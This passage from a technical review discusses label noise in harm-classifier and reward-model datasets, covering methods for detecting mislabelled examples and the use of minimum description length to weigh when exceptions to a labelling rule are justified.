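They argue that where ρ(x) is high, the wrong label dominates and the model overfits. The wrong label dominates only where ρ(x) is above one half. Below that, a model that pools many similar prompts still gets them right, as in the earlier example of a hundred pairs with ten flipped labels. But an exception often has few similar prompts to pool, so a flexible model may memorise the wrong labels along with the correct ones.

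Looking for difficult examples does not separate the two either. *RLTHF* (2025) presents a method for directing human labelling to the examples that need it most, and reports that labelling errors in public datasets are mixed in with the hard examples the method selects.

### Noise estimates for public preference datasets

Pan and colleagues estimated how much label noise five public datasets contain before training reward models with a method that leaves out suspect labels. They used Cleanlab, an open-source tool for flagging labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. The estimated noise ratio is the share of examples that Cleanlab flagged.

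| Dataset | Source of labels | Examples | Flagged | Estimated noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and language models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | Humans | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | Humans | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | Humans | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

These ratios measure how often a label is surprising given a model's predictions, not how often the label is wrong. A correct label on a rare exception can be surprising. The low figure for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, does not show that its labels are right, because a consistent bias would not be surprising. The setup may also have inflated the highest figures. Pan and colleagues study reward models that learn from labels on single responses, while HH-RLHF consists of comparisons. Whether a labeller preferred a response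 depends partly on the alternative, so the check could flag correct comparisons if it used single responses.

*RLTHF* gives a lower figure for HH-RLHF. Its reward model's predictions differed from 25% of the labels in that dataset and 20% of those in TL;DR, a summarisation dataset. The researchers flipped those labels and trained assistant models on both versions of the data. The models trained on the flipped labels improved more, which suggests that flipping corrected more errors than it introduced, though some of the flipped labels may have been correct labels for unusual cases. HH-RLHF probably has many unreliable labels, but estimates of 25% and 39% for the same dataset show how much the result depends on the method.

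### The HaloGuard adjudication

Wrong labels in a test set make a harm classifier's measured errors hard to interpret. *HaloGuard 1.0* (July 2026) reviewed 1,420 cases in which its classifier disagreed with the label in an English benchmark. It judged each case against the classifier's constitution, the written policy also used to generate the training data. By its count, the benchmark label was wrong in 731 cases and the classifier in 648. It left the other 41 unresolved as ambiguous.

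The benchmark label was wrong for 77% of the apparent misses (prompts labelled harmful that the classifier passed) but only 3% of the apparent over-flags (prompts labelled safe that it flagged). These percentages imply about 930 misses and 490 over-flags. The prompts that the team considered mislabelled include "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination". The developers suggest that benchmark labellers err on the side of caution, which would make the noise class-conditional.

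After the corrections, the smaller HaloGuard model's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%. Its false-alarm rate fell from 4.3% to 3.2%, mostly because the corrections increased the number of harmless prompts, which is the denominator of that rate.

The guard's developers made these judgements using their own policy. They reviewed only disagreements, so mistakes shared by the classifier and the benchmark went uncorrected, and the review could lower the measured error rates but not raise them. A joke about men might break the benchmark's rules, which would make the label correct by that standard. Some of the 731 "mislabels" may therefore reflect different values or gaps in the benchmark's definition. The finding that nearly all the over-flags are real errors is more credible because it counts against the developers' own product.

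Confirmation from a dataset's maintainers is stronger evidence of label errors. In *VMODA*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found inconsistent or controversial labels in five public benchmarks of sexual, violent and other unsuitable images. They checked the cases by hand and sent corrections to the maintainers, who have confirmed the changes for two of the datasets.

### Disagreement as information

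Counting mislabels assumes that each prompt has one correct label. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty called this a myth in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015). *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* describes their CrowdTruth framework as treating disagreement as often a sign of real ambiguity, which a single combined label hides. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that variation also comes from subjectivity and from questions with several plausible answers, and that it affects the evaluation of models as well as their training. Safety labels partly fit this view. In DICES, a dataset of safety judgements on conversations, demographic factors predicted disagreement, which purely random mistakes would not produce.

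Davani and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, also object to majority votes on statistical grounds. Majority voting can add noise even when each labeller is consistent, because the majority may label one sentence as hate speech and a similar one as acceptable.

The majority's rule can also be harder to describe than any single labeller's rule. Suppose one labeller flags posts that name a real person, another flags profanity, and a third flags wishes of harm. The majority flags a post if it meets at least two of these three conditions. Writing that rule out takes three clauses of two conditions each. A complexity penalty would then count against the majority's labels, even though each labeller's rule has only one condition.

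*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of data labelling, argues that majority voting suppresses minority views on toxicity and safety, and that the resulting labels typically reflect a Western, white and male perspective. Recruiting different labellers can change which views prevail, and therefore which labels are treated as correct.

### One standard, fixed by guidelines

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to collect labels. Descriptive labelling asks people for their own judgement, while prescriptive labelling asks them to apply one standard set out in the guidelines. Neither is better in general, but a platform that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive labels, because its filter has to pass or block each message however much people disagree about it. If dataset creators don't choose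 between the two, they get labels that neither represent people's views properly nor apply one standard consistently.

Röttger and colleagues had 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, in three groups of 20 with different instructions.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Use your own judgement | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
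| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement corrected for chance. It is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by guessing, and 1 when they agree perfectly. The first group's 73.9% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.20 because people guessing with the same overall frequencies would agree about 67% of the time. The short definition produced no better agreement than personal judgement, so the high agreement seems to have come from the detail in the guidelines. High agreement shows that people can apply a standard consistently, whether or not the standard is right.

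The prescriptive approach treats disagreement between labellers as an error to fix, either in how they applied the guidelines or in the guidelines themselves. It also makes the chosen standard visible, so outsiders can criticise it. However, Röttger and colleagues concede that choosing one standard may disregard minority views, and that guidelines inevitably have gaps, which labellers must fill with their own judgement.

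*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that labellers also record which guideline they relied on for each item. This would be especially useful for exceptions, because a "harmless" label that cites the clause on clinicians is probably deliberate, while the same label with no applicable clause suggests a mistake or a gap in the definition.

Developers can combine the two approaches by first collecting personal judgements to find the prompts people disagree on, then making rulings on those prompts for labellers to apply.

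### What counts as overfitting

Suppose a post quotes a slur to criticise it, and six of ten labellers mark the post harmful. The table gives the cross-entropy loss for three possible outputs of a harm classifier. In the first column of losses, the target is 60%, the share of labellers who marked the post harmful. In the other two, the target is the label the guidelines require.

| Probability of "harmful" | Target: 60% share | Guidelines say harmful | Guidelines exempt quotation |
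|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 1.85 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.01 | 2.77 | 4.61 | 0.01 |

On the descriptive view, the best output is 0.60. A classifier that outputs 0.99 has overfitted if it memorised one labeller's answer instead of learning the spread of answers. On the prescriptive view, 0.60 is never the best output when the guidelines decide the case. If they exempt quotation, six of the ten labels are noise, and the classifier should confidently predict the answer in the other four.

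The views also call for different held-out data. If the classifier is meant to predict a population's judgements, a developer can test it on new labels from that population. If it is meant to enforce a policy, the developer needs held-out labels that someone has checked against the policy. Otherwise, if most labellers overlook the exemption for quotation, a classifier that also overlooks it will score well on their labels.

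A descriptive model with a separate output for each labeller should learn a labeller's consistent habits, such as always flagging profanity, because they help predict that person's future labels. A prescriptive classifier should not learn to flag profanity unless the policy prohibits it.

On the prescriptive view, a case in a specification gap has no correct label until someone rules on it. For example, a classifier may have learned to allow quoted slurs because a few labellers happened to allow them. With the same weights, this learned exception would be correct if the policy writers later exempt quotation and an error if they prohibit it.

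## How overfitting to wrong labels is detected

People could check every label in a training set against an agreed standard, but few developers can afford to do that for hundreds of thousands of labels. Automatic methods narrow the search, nearly always by flagging labels that are hard to predict from the rest of the data. These labels may be wrong, or they may mark real exceptions.

Two prompts from earlier show why wrong labels are hard to detect. One labeller wrongly marked a question about killing a zombie process as harmful. Another labeller rightly marked a question about killing the process that runs a hospital ventilator as harmful. If both prompts are in a training set with several hundred harmless questions about computer processes, a good detector of wrong labels would flag only the zombie prompt.

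### Training and held-out curves

The simplest check needs only a held-out set. The developer measures the error on both the training set and the held-out set after each epoch, or pass over the training data. If the training error keeps falling while the held-out error levels off or rises, the model has begun to fit peculiarities of the training labels, though the error curves don't show which labels.

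*Beyond Binary Preferences* reports such curves for a reward model trained on preference pairs with seven possible labels, from −3 (the first response is much worse) to +3 (much better). The model came to predict the exact label for about 85% of training pairs but only 55% of validation pairs. Its predictions were within one level of the label for about 95% of training pairs and 85% of validation pairs. The paper takes the validation figures as evidence that the model learned the order of the levels and did not merely memorise examples, though it probably did some of both. By Feldman's result, the 30-point gap in exact predictions corresponds to an average memorisation score of about 0.3. Much of this memorisation may come from labels whose exact strength nobody could predict, such as "better" where another labeller would have chosen "slightly better".

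The gap between training and held-out error also doesn't reliably show whether the fitted labels are wrong. Memorising the correct ventilator label widens the gap if the held-out set has no similar prompt, because training error falls while held-out error stays the same. If labellers make the same mistake in both sets, a model that learns it also predicts the held-out labels, so the mistake produces no gap.

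### Cross-split prediction

A developer can find individual wrong labels by checking each label against the prediction of a model that wasn't trained on it. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI did this for its 2022 moderation system, a small language model that scored text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. OpenAI periodically split the training data into two parts, trained a separate model on each, and had each model score the other part. It flagged any label that disagreed with the prediction, and auditors reviewed a random portion of the flagged examples. If more than 30% of that portion was mislabelled, labellers went through all the flagged examples again.

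Suppose the check flags 1,000 labels and the auditors examine 100. If 35 are wrong, labellers redo all 1,000. If 25 are wrong, the rule doesn't require relabelling, and around 250 wrong labels may stay in the data.

The method would also flag a lone ventilator prompt, because all the other questions about processes in the scoring model's training data are harmless. Six such prompts would be less likely to be flagged. If the data is split randomly in half, the chance that all six land in the same half is about 3%. Otherwise each model trains on at least one, though one may not be enough to prevent the flags. Relabelling protects exceptions better than deletion does, because a person looks at the prompt again, but that person has to know why the prompt is harmful.

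OpenAI also audited its labellers directly. How often labeller and auditor agreed was a poor measure, because about 97% of randomly sampled traffic was safe and a labeller who marked everything safe would nearly always agree with the auditor. For each category, the auditors instead took ten examples labelled undesired and ten that the classifier scored above 50%, and computed an F1 score. This sample would leave out most harmful text that both the labeller and the classifier had missed.

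### Margins and examples learned late

Other methods need only one training run, provided the developer records the model's output for every training example at every epoch. They work because neural networks tend to learn common patterns first and labels that don't fit those patterns later. One method calculates each example's margin, which is the model's probability (or raw score) for the given label minus its highest value for any other label. The average margin over training is called the "area under the margin", and a low or negative average suggests that the label is wrong.

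*AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of detection methods, explains the idea as a tension between memorisation, which pulls the model toward the given label, and updates from similar examples, which pull it toward their labels. The invented figures below show the probability the model assigns to the given label.

| Prompt and given label | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Average margin |
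|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing weeds, "harmless" (correct) | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Killing a zombie process, "harmful" (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.28 |
| Killing the ventilator process, "harmful" (correct) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.28 |

By the fourth epoch the model fits all three labels, so its final predictions can't be used to tell which labels are wrong. The average margin flags both the zombie prompt and the ventilator prompt.

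*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) includes in its comparison a related method that counts the epochs until the model first predicts the given label. The count is one for the weeds prompt and four for the other two. "Forgetting" scores count how often the model stops predicting a given label that it had predicted earlier in training. Both methods need several epochs, but reward models often go through their data only once, which leaves a single measurement for each pair.

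### Confident learning

Confident learning, the method behind Cleanlab, allows for a model that is surer of one class than of another. It usually relies on cross-validation: the developer divides the data into several parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others. Pickler and colleagues set out the steps that follow, of which this is one common version:

1. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over all examples labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
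2. Give an example a "confident label" if its predicted probability for some class exceeds that class's threshold. If it exceeds both thresholds, take the more probable class.
3. Count the examples for each combination of given label and confident label.
4. Scale the counts up to the size of each class to estimate how many labels are wrong, and flag that many, starting with the lowest probability for the given label.

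Suppose the thresholds are 0.80 for "harmful" and 0.95 for "harmless". The zombie prompt is labelled "harmful", but its predicted probability of being harmless is 0.97. That is above 0.95, so confident learning counts it as a suspected error. For another prompt labelled "harmful", the predicted probability of being harmless is 0.90. Comparing the prediction with the label would flag this prompt, but confident learning doesn't count it because 0.90 is below the 0.95 threshold.

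Suppose 1,000 prompts are labeled "harmful", of which 700 are confidently harmful, 50 confidently harmless and 250 neither. The estimated number of errors is 1,000 × 50/750, or about 67.

The ventilator prompt would again get a probability of harm near 0.03, like the zombie prompt. The estimate also depends on an assumption about the noise. As Goswami and colleagues point out, most early work assumed class-conditional noise, and errors that cluster on difficult prompts violate that assumption.

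### Disagreement in an ensemble

With more computing power, a developer can train twenty models, each on a random half of the data. About ten of them will not have trained on the zombie prompt. The consensus score is the share of those ten that predict the prompt's given label, "harmful". If only one does, the score is 0.1. Comparing models trained with and without the prompt gives the memorisation score.

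If five of the ten models predict "harmful", the prompt is probably ambiguous or the data on it too thin. If nine contradict the label, the label is unusual. But the models' errors are not independent. None of the models was trained on a ventilator prompt, so all ten will probably contradict the correct label for one.

*Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) describes a proposal for separating rare examples from ambiguous ones by adding artificial variants of each example to the data. Trust in the example's label should then rise if the example was only rare and stay low if it is ambiguous. But variants of the zombie prompt would repeat its wrong label, so trust in that label would probably rise too.

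### Input reduction

Input reduction examines which words a prediction depends on, so it needs a trained classifier and someone to read the results. Markov and colleagues removed tokens from training examples one at a time until the classifier's score dropped below 0.8. This cut the average example from 722.3 characters to 15.9. The remaining tokens, called key tokens, are the few words that keep the score high.

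OpenAI used outside classifiers and keyword lists, not human readers, to check the key tokens. It judged about 97% of them to be unsafe and concluded that the classifier was usually relying on the right features. But an unsafe word can also be the wrong basis for a prediction. A keyword list would count "kill" as unsafe, for example, yet a classifier that depends on that word will flag questions about killing a Python process.

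OpenAI's staff reviewed the other 3% by hand and found that irrelevant symbols, such as the full stop, contributed to the score. Some remainders were long and close to the original text, which suggested that the classifier had memorised the example. The classifier also handled misspellings badly. For example, an insult written with spaces between its letters was reduced to the fragment "e s".

A long remainder suggests that the classifier memorised the prompt, but not that the label is wrong. If the classifier had memorised either the ventilator prompt or the zombie prompt word for word, removing almost any token from that prompt might lower the score. A reviewer who reads the remainder can at least notice the word "ventilator".

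### "All immigrants" and its repair

OpenAI's classifier sometimes marked the phrase "all immigrants." on its own as hate. The phrase appeared in 21 training examples, 17 labelled undesired and 4 labelled safe. One of the safe examples warned that a person who threatened to kill all immigrants would be jailed. A classifier that used only the phrase would minimise its loss on these examples by giving a probability of 17/21, or 0.81, that the text was undesired. To do better, it would have to use the rest of the sentence, where the important words were sometimes deliberately misspelled, such as "D3ath".

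This can happen even when every label is correct. The classifier overfitted to the mix of examples, in which the phrase was nearly always part of an attack. Cross-split prediction would be a poor check because both halves would probably contain mostly hateful examples, and both models could learn the same shortcut. It would be most likely to flag the four safe labels.

Before each release, staff also tried to provoke errors by hand. They found that the classifier gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many of the hateful training examples were short tweets. It also gave high scores to text containing words that can refer to race, such as "black", even when the text was about cats.

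To fix the problem, OpenAI added about 69,000 synthetic examples made from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". The sentence was labeled hateful if the subject was a demographic group and safe if it was an object such as "black blanket". Neither the insult nor the word "black" was enough to predict the label, so a classifier had to consider the insult together with its subject.

Markov and colleagues measured the effect by AUPRC, which summarizes precision and recall over all thresholds; a perfect score is 1. They tested on real traffic and averaged the results of three training runs. The last column shows results with 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic added.

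| Category | Public data | With synthetic examples | With real traffic as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hate with threats or calls for violence | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Adding the contrasting examples helped with hate, the problem they addressed, but cut the score for graphic violence by more than two fifths. Adding real labelled traffic then brought larger gains in all three categories. Performance fell when OpenAI added twice as many machine-generated examples as it had labelled ones without checking the labels on the generated examples.

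### Why a noisy validation set gave no gain

Goswami and colleagues counted over 50 papers on learning from wrong labels by 2023, but fewer than 15 tested on text. George and colleagues then compared ten detectors on 19 text and tabular datasets, training about three million models. In the main experiments, the labels came from imperfect rules, such as one that marks a film review as positive if it contains a certain word. Each detector ranked the training labels by how much to trust them. The researchers removed the least trusted share and trained a final classifier on the rest.

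Developers usually choose how much data to remove by trying several values and comparing the results on a validation set. Filtering improved the final classifier in most cases when the validation labels were clean. When those labels had the same kind of errors as the training labels, filtering gave no gain over using all the data, and removing nothing usually scored best on the validation set.

Removing wrong labels from the training set can increase validation error if the validation set contains the same mistakes. Suppose labellers mark every nurse's question about lethal doses as harmful, and these questions make up 5% of both the training and validation sets. A classifier trained on all the data learns the mistake and scores 0% error on the validation labels. If a detector removes the wrong labels from the training set and the new classifier gets the nurses' questions right, its validation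 error is 5%.

Purely random errors would do less damage. If a share q of validation labels is flipped at random, then

measured error = q + (1 − 2q) × true error

With q = 0.1, classifiers with true error rates of 2% and 5% would have measured error rates of 11.6% and 14.0%. Given enough validation examples, the better classifier would still have the lower measured error. Wrong labels can lead to choosing the worse classifier when they follow a pattern that a model can learn.

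George and colleagues conclude that filtering depends on clean labels, and that a developer who has them might do better to train on them directly. They had more success with relabelling, where correcting the least trusted 10% of labels usually beat correcting a random 10%. Detectors also tended to remove more examples from rare classes, and how well a detector did on randomly flipped labels did not predict how well it did on rule-made ones. After filtering, the final classifier usually needed weaker regularisation. This fits the idea that a complexity penalty partly compensates for wrong labels, so its right strength depends on how many of them remain.

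### Detection since 2024

Researchers have since reduced the bias against rare classes by calibrating models, which means adjusting their probabilities to match how often they are right. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, trace the bias to models that are underconfident on rare classes and overconfident on common ones. In a test on text messages, the five least trusted labels before calibration were all "spam", the rarer class, and three of them were correct. After calibration, the five included the labels of two advertisements that the labelling rules had wrongly marked as legitimate.

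Calibration worked best with clean labels, but calibrating on a set with the usual errors was no worse than not calibrating. Chibane and colleagues still chose their other settings on a clean validation set, so this does not overturn the 2024 finding. Calibration adjusts probabilities by class, so it treats two prompts with the same label and the same probabilities identically. It therefore does not separate the zombie prompt from the ventilator prompt.

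Pickler and colleagues compared detectors on image and tabular data and found that no method was best in every case. The most reliable method averaged the model's probabilities over all epochs and then took the margin. Predicting each example with a model that had not seen it did not consistently help, so the extra training runs may not be worthwhile. The comparison let each detector flag as many examples as there were wrong labels, but developers rarely know that number in advance.

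The clearest evidence that automated detection can fail comes from *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (October 2026), which audits a collection of 400,000 scanned documents. Many of the labels are wrong because nobody had specified the boundaries between categories, and the errors go in the same direction in the training, validation and test sets. A model trained on these labels learns the mistaken convention and is confident in it, so confident learning misses the errors. The paper argues that methods based on margins or losses fail for the same reason, and concludes that only human review can establish the error rate. A gap in a harm policy could have the same effect if all the labellers filled it in the same way.

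### Training on deliberately corrupted labels

Developers can also add wrong labels on purpose and measure the effect on accuracy. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (March 2026) did this with its seven-level preference labels, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One set of runs replaced 25% to 100% of the labels with random ones, and another moved labels up or down by one level. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench and on three of its four parts. "Hard chat" consists of more difficult conversations.

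| Training labels | Average | Safety | Hard chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.3% | 89.7% | 72.8% | 80.4% |
| 25% random | 80.4% | 88.5% | 67.8% | 72.2% |
| 50% random | 75.7% | 87.8% | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| 75% random | 72.2% | 74.3% | 54.8% | 72.4% |
| 100% random | 53.2% | 48.0% | 44.1% | 66.8% |
| 100% shifted by one level | 84.6% | 85.3% | 69.3% | 88.1% |

With 100% random labels, the average is close to guessing, as expected. The results with milder noise are less impressive than they look, because a random label often favours the right response. Of the seven levels, three favour each response and one is a tie. When half the labels are replaced, about 21% of pairs that had a preferred response end up with the wrong one, and about 71% keep the right one. Shifting a label by one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses a preference.

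The training curves help rule out memorisation. As more labels shifted, accuracy on the training labels fell, while accuracy on the unaltered validation labels hardly changed. A model that had memorised the shifted labels would have kept its training accuracy high.

With half the labels random, the safety score fell the least, by 1.9 points, while the reasoning score fell by 18.5. With 75% random, however, safety fell by 15.4 points and reasoning by only 8.0. The paper suggests that safety preferences have a clearer signal. If so, a simple rule that most labels support, such as preferring a refusal when a request is plainly dangerous, could account for much of the safety score. The small drop at 50% would then be weak evidence of how well the model handles exceptions to that rule. A 1.9-point drop could be a slight decline across all types of case, or the complete loss of one type that makes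 up 2% of the safety pairs.

Scores in individual categories also changed more than the overall average. With every label shifted, the average rose by 0.3 points, but safety fell by 4.4 and hard chat by 3.5, while reasoning rose by 7.7. Some of this may be chance, since the average was lower with 75% of labels shifted (80.8%) than with all of them shifted. With 25% random labels, the average was almost the same as the original on a second benchmark, RM-Bench (65.5% and 65.4%), but fell by 3.9 points on RewardBench, although the paper describes performance as matching the original.

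## Description length and the price of an exception

When a label is flagged, a developer can either write an exception to cover it or treat it as a suspected mistake. A complexity penalty gives the developer a way to decide by penalizing each exception, but the penalty in the "kill" example, where each clause counted as much as two training mistakes, was arbitrary. The minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, replaces that arbitrary penalty with a calculated one. It measures both a rule and the rule's mistakes in bits, so a developer can add them up.

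### A message in two parts

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the prompts in a dataset, but only the sender has the labels. The sender can transmit each "harmful" or "harmless" at a cost of one bit. Alternatively, the sender can transmit a rule that predicts most of the labels, followed by a list of corrections. As Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, puts it, the best hypothesis H for the data D minimises

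L(H) + L(D | H)

Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number needed to state the data given the hypothesis. This scheme is called a two-part code.

In the best possible code, an outcome with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so an outcome with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. Grünwald gives the example of a string of 10,000 binary digits with about four times as many 0s as 1s and no other pattern. The uneven proportions alone allow compression to about 7,200 bits. A string of fair coin tosses almost certainly can't be compressed.

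A short rule that fits the data is evidence of a real pattern because there are so few short rules. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) counts at most 2ᵏ predictors with a description of k bits or fewer. There are therefore at most about a million rules of 20 bits or fewer, while 100 yes-or-no labels can form 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. If the labels were coin tosses, the chance that any of those rules fitted all 100 would be at most 2⁻⁸⁰. A rule that lists all the labels can fit any set of them, so its fit is not evidence of a real pattern.

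### What a clause has to save

Take a rule that mislabels 100 of 10,000 prompts. To correct it, the sender has to identify which 100, and the number of ways to choose k items from n gives the cost:

bits to list k mistakes among n items = log₂ [ n! / (k! (n − k)!) ]

Identifying which 100 of 10,000 prompts the rule gets wrong takes about 803 bits. The sender also has to state the original rule and the number of mistakes, but these take the same number of bits with or without a new clause, so they don't affect the comparison.

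Two possible exceptions each take 200 bits to state. The first fixes 40 mistakes but creates 5 new ones, leaving 65. The second fixes 10 and creates none. The last row of the table shows the second exception with ten times as much data at the same rates.

| Prompts | Clause | Mistakes before | Mistakes after | Bits saved on the list | Net of the clause's 200 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Fixes 40, breaks 5 | 100 | 65 | 242 | +42 |
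| 10,000 | Fixes 10 | 100 | 90 | 67 | −133 |
| 100,000 | Fixes 100 | 1,000 | 900 | 670 | +470 |

With 10,000 prompts, the first clause is worth adding but the second is not. With 100,000 prompts, the second clause easily saves more than the 200 bits needed to describe it, even though the exception and its share of the prompts are unchanged.

At this error rate, each mistake removed from the list saves 6.6 to 7 bits. A 200-bit clause therefore has to fix about 30 more mistakes than it creates, whether the dataset has 10,000 prompts or 100,000. Those 30 mistakes are 0.3% of the smaller dataset and 0.03% of the larger one. Suppose a hundred real exceptions each cover one prompt in 10,000. Almost none of these exceptions justifies a clause in a dataset of 100,000 prompts, which has about ten examples of each, but nearly all of them do in a dataset of a million, which has about a hundred.

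There is therefore no fixed number of exceptions that a model should have. Grünwald illustrates the general point with the exponential function, which no polynomial matches exactly. As the sample grows, the minimum description length principle leads to polynomials of higher and higher degree, which approximate the function more closely.

The number also depends on how briefly someone can state each exception. Suppose clauses are built from a vocabulary of 1,024 concepts, such as "clinician" and "dose", so that naming a concept takes 10 bits. The clause that fixes 10 mistakes saves 67 bits, so it is worth adding only if it needs six concepts or fewer. A different vocabulary could change whether the clause is worth adding.

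Label noise also increases the number of mistakes a clause must fix to justify its length. If 2,000 of the 10,000 labels contradict the rule, each mistake adds only about 2 bits to the list, because mistakes are common. A 200-bit clause then has to fix nearly 100 more mistakes than it creates.

The ventilator prompt, a lone example of a real exception, doesn't justify a clause under any of these conditions. Adding it to the list of corrections takes about 7 bits, and hardly any clause is that short. The list preserves the correct label for that prompt but doesn't help with the next question about a ventilator. This approach conflicts with Feldman's argument, which favours fitting such examples because a few of them will turn out to matter. A two-part code also treats the mislabelled question about a zombie process exactly as it treats the ventilator prompt.

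### Codes as priors

Choosing a code for hypotheses is equivalent to choosing a Bayesian prior, a probability for each hypothesis before seeing the data. If a hypothesis takes L(H) bits to state, its prior probability is 2 to the power −L(H), and

L(H) + L(D | H) = −log₂ [ P(H) × P(D | H) ]

The hypothesis with the shortest two-part message is therefore the most probable one given the data. A 200-bit clause starts with odds of 2²⁰⁰ to 1 against it. The 40 errors it fixes and the 5 it introduces together improve those odds by a factor of 2²⁴², so the final odds are 2⁴² to 1, or about four trillion to one, in its favour.

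Those odds are not credible, because the calculation treats every label as independent evidence. If all 40 labels came from one labeller who misread the written policy, the clause describes that misreading.

A Bayesian can also average over all the hypotheses instead of picking one. Suppose two rules each have a prior probability of 1/4, and each gives the labels a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A two-part message using either rule takes 102 bits, while a code that averages over both, weighted by their priors, takes 101. *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025), drawing on a later book by Grünwald, notes that this averaged code is never longer than the two-part code. But if a harm classifier averages many rules, a policy writer has no single list of exceptions to read.

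### Consistent mistakes compress well

In Rissanen's view, as Grünwald explains it, noise is whatever a given model leaves uncompressed, rather than a departure from an intended standard. This view does not require assuming that a true distribution exists.

Suppose again that labellers wrongly mark all nurses' questions about lethal doses as harmful, and that 500 of 10,000 prompts are such questions. A rule that allows them now disagrees with 600 labels instead of 100, and each disagreement has to be listed. Adding the clause "questions from nurses about doses are harmful" would save about 2,465 bits, ten times as much as the useful exception above. Minimising description length therefore favours the clause, even though it reproduces the labellers' mistake. Like other complexity penalties, description length does not protect against biased labelling.

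### A rare, grave harm

Suppose that 3 of the rule's 100 mistakes are requests for help in growing a dangerous pathogen, worded as routine laboratory questions. A 200-bit clause would catch all three but save only 20 bits, so the principle rejects it. Each missed request counts the same as a misclassified joke, although a single one could contribute to thousands of deaths. Even with ten times the data and 30 such requests, the clause would save only about as many bits as it adds. Weighting all mistakes equally gives the wrong answer here because it accounts for how often the rule is wrong but not for the harm that results.

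The obvious fix is to multiply the penalty for each grave mistake by a weight w. The clause then saves 20w bits on the three requests, so it is worth adding at any weight above about 10. But the same weight also applies when a label is wrong. The table shows the bits saved by a clause that fits three grave labels and by a clause that fits one.

| Weight on a grave mistake | Saved by fitting three labels | Saved by fitting one label | What a 200-bit charge allows |
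|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 7 | Neither clause |
| 20 | 399 | 133 | The clause with three labels |
| 100 | 1,993 | 663 | Both clauses |

At a weight of 100, one labeller's mistake is enough to create an exception. The weighted sum is roughly the description length of a dataset in which each grave label appears 100 times, as if 100 people had independently agreed on it, and no longer that of the real data. This weighting therefore weakens the protection against overfitting in the category with the fewest labels.

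That may still be the right decision. In the earlier example with a 20% labelling error rate, a lone label that contradicted the rule had a 0.31 probability of being correct. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, blocking prompts with a 31% chance of being dangerous is clearly sensible. But the weight makes the decision more cautious without adding evidence that the exception is real, so a developer who later counts such clauses as discoveries about harm will be misled.

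A tidier approach accounts for the severity of errors in the threshold rather than in the labels. If a miss is c times as bad as a false alarm, the classifier should flag a prompt when its probability of harm exceeds 1/(1 + c), which is about 1% for c = 100. However, this works only if the classifier still distinguishes the dangerous prompts. Suppose the data contain 1,000 laboratory questions and the criterion has already removed the clause that separated the three dangerous ones from the rest. The classifier then gives every laboratory question a 0.3% probability of harm, which is below the threshold, so all of them pass.

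Collecting more evidence is a better fix than using a larger weight. Specialists could write and check 50 more requests of the dangerous kind, and the clause would then save more than 300 bits without any weighting. They would also need to write harmless lookalikes to see what else the clause catches. Alternatively, the specialists' knowledge can be built into the prior. If they think the clause is as likely as not to be needed, stating it takes one bit, and three labels are more than enough to justify it. If neither option is available, a larger weight is a reasonable stopgap, provided someone checks the few labels it applies to.

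### Why counting parameters fails

The calculations so far assumed a rule made of clauses. A neural network is made of weights, and the simplest way to measure its description length is to multiply the number of weights by the bits used to store each one. A model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each takes 128 billion bits. Since 10,000 yes-or-no labels take at most 10,000 bits to transmit, a developer who used this measure would always reject the network and list the labels, even though networks of this size predict new labels well.

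The storage size of a model's parameters overstates their description length because most of the stored digits don't matter to the predictions. A two-part code states each parameter only to a limited precision, and the best precision depends on the amount of data. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) gives the classical result that, for a well-behaved statistical family with k parameters and N data points, the parameters add about (k/2) log₂ N bits. For two parameters and 10,000 data points, that is 13 bits. For 8 billion parameters and the same number of data points, it would be 53 billion bits, but the formula assumes that the family describes the data correctly and that there are far more data points than parameters, and neither assumption holds here.

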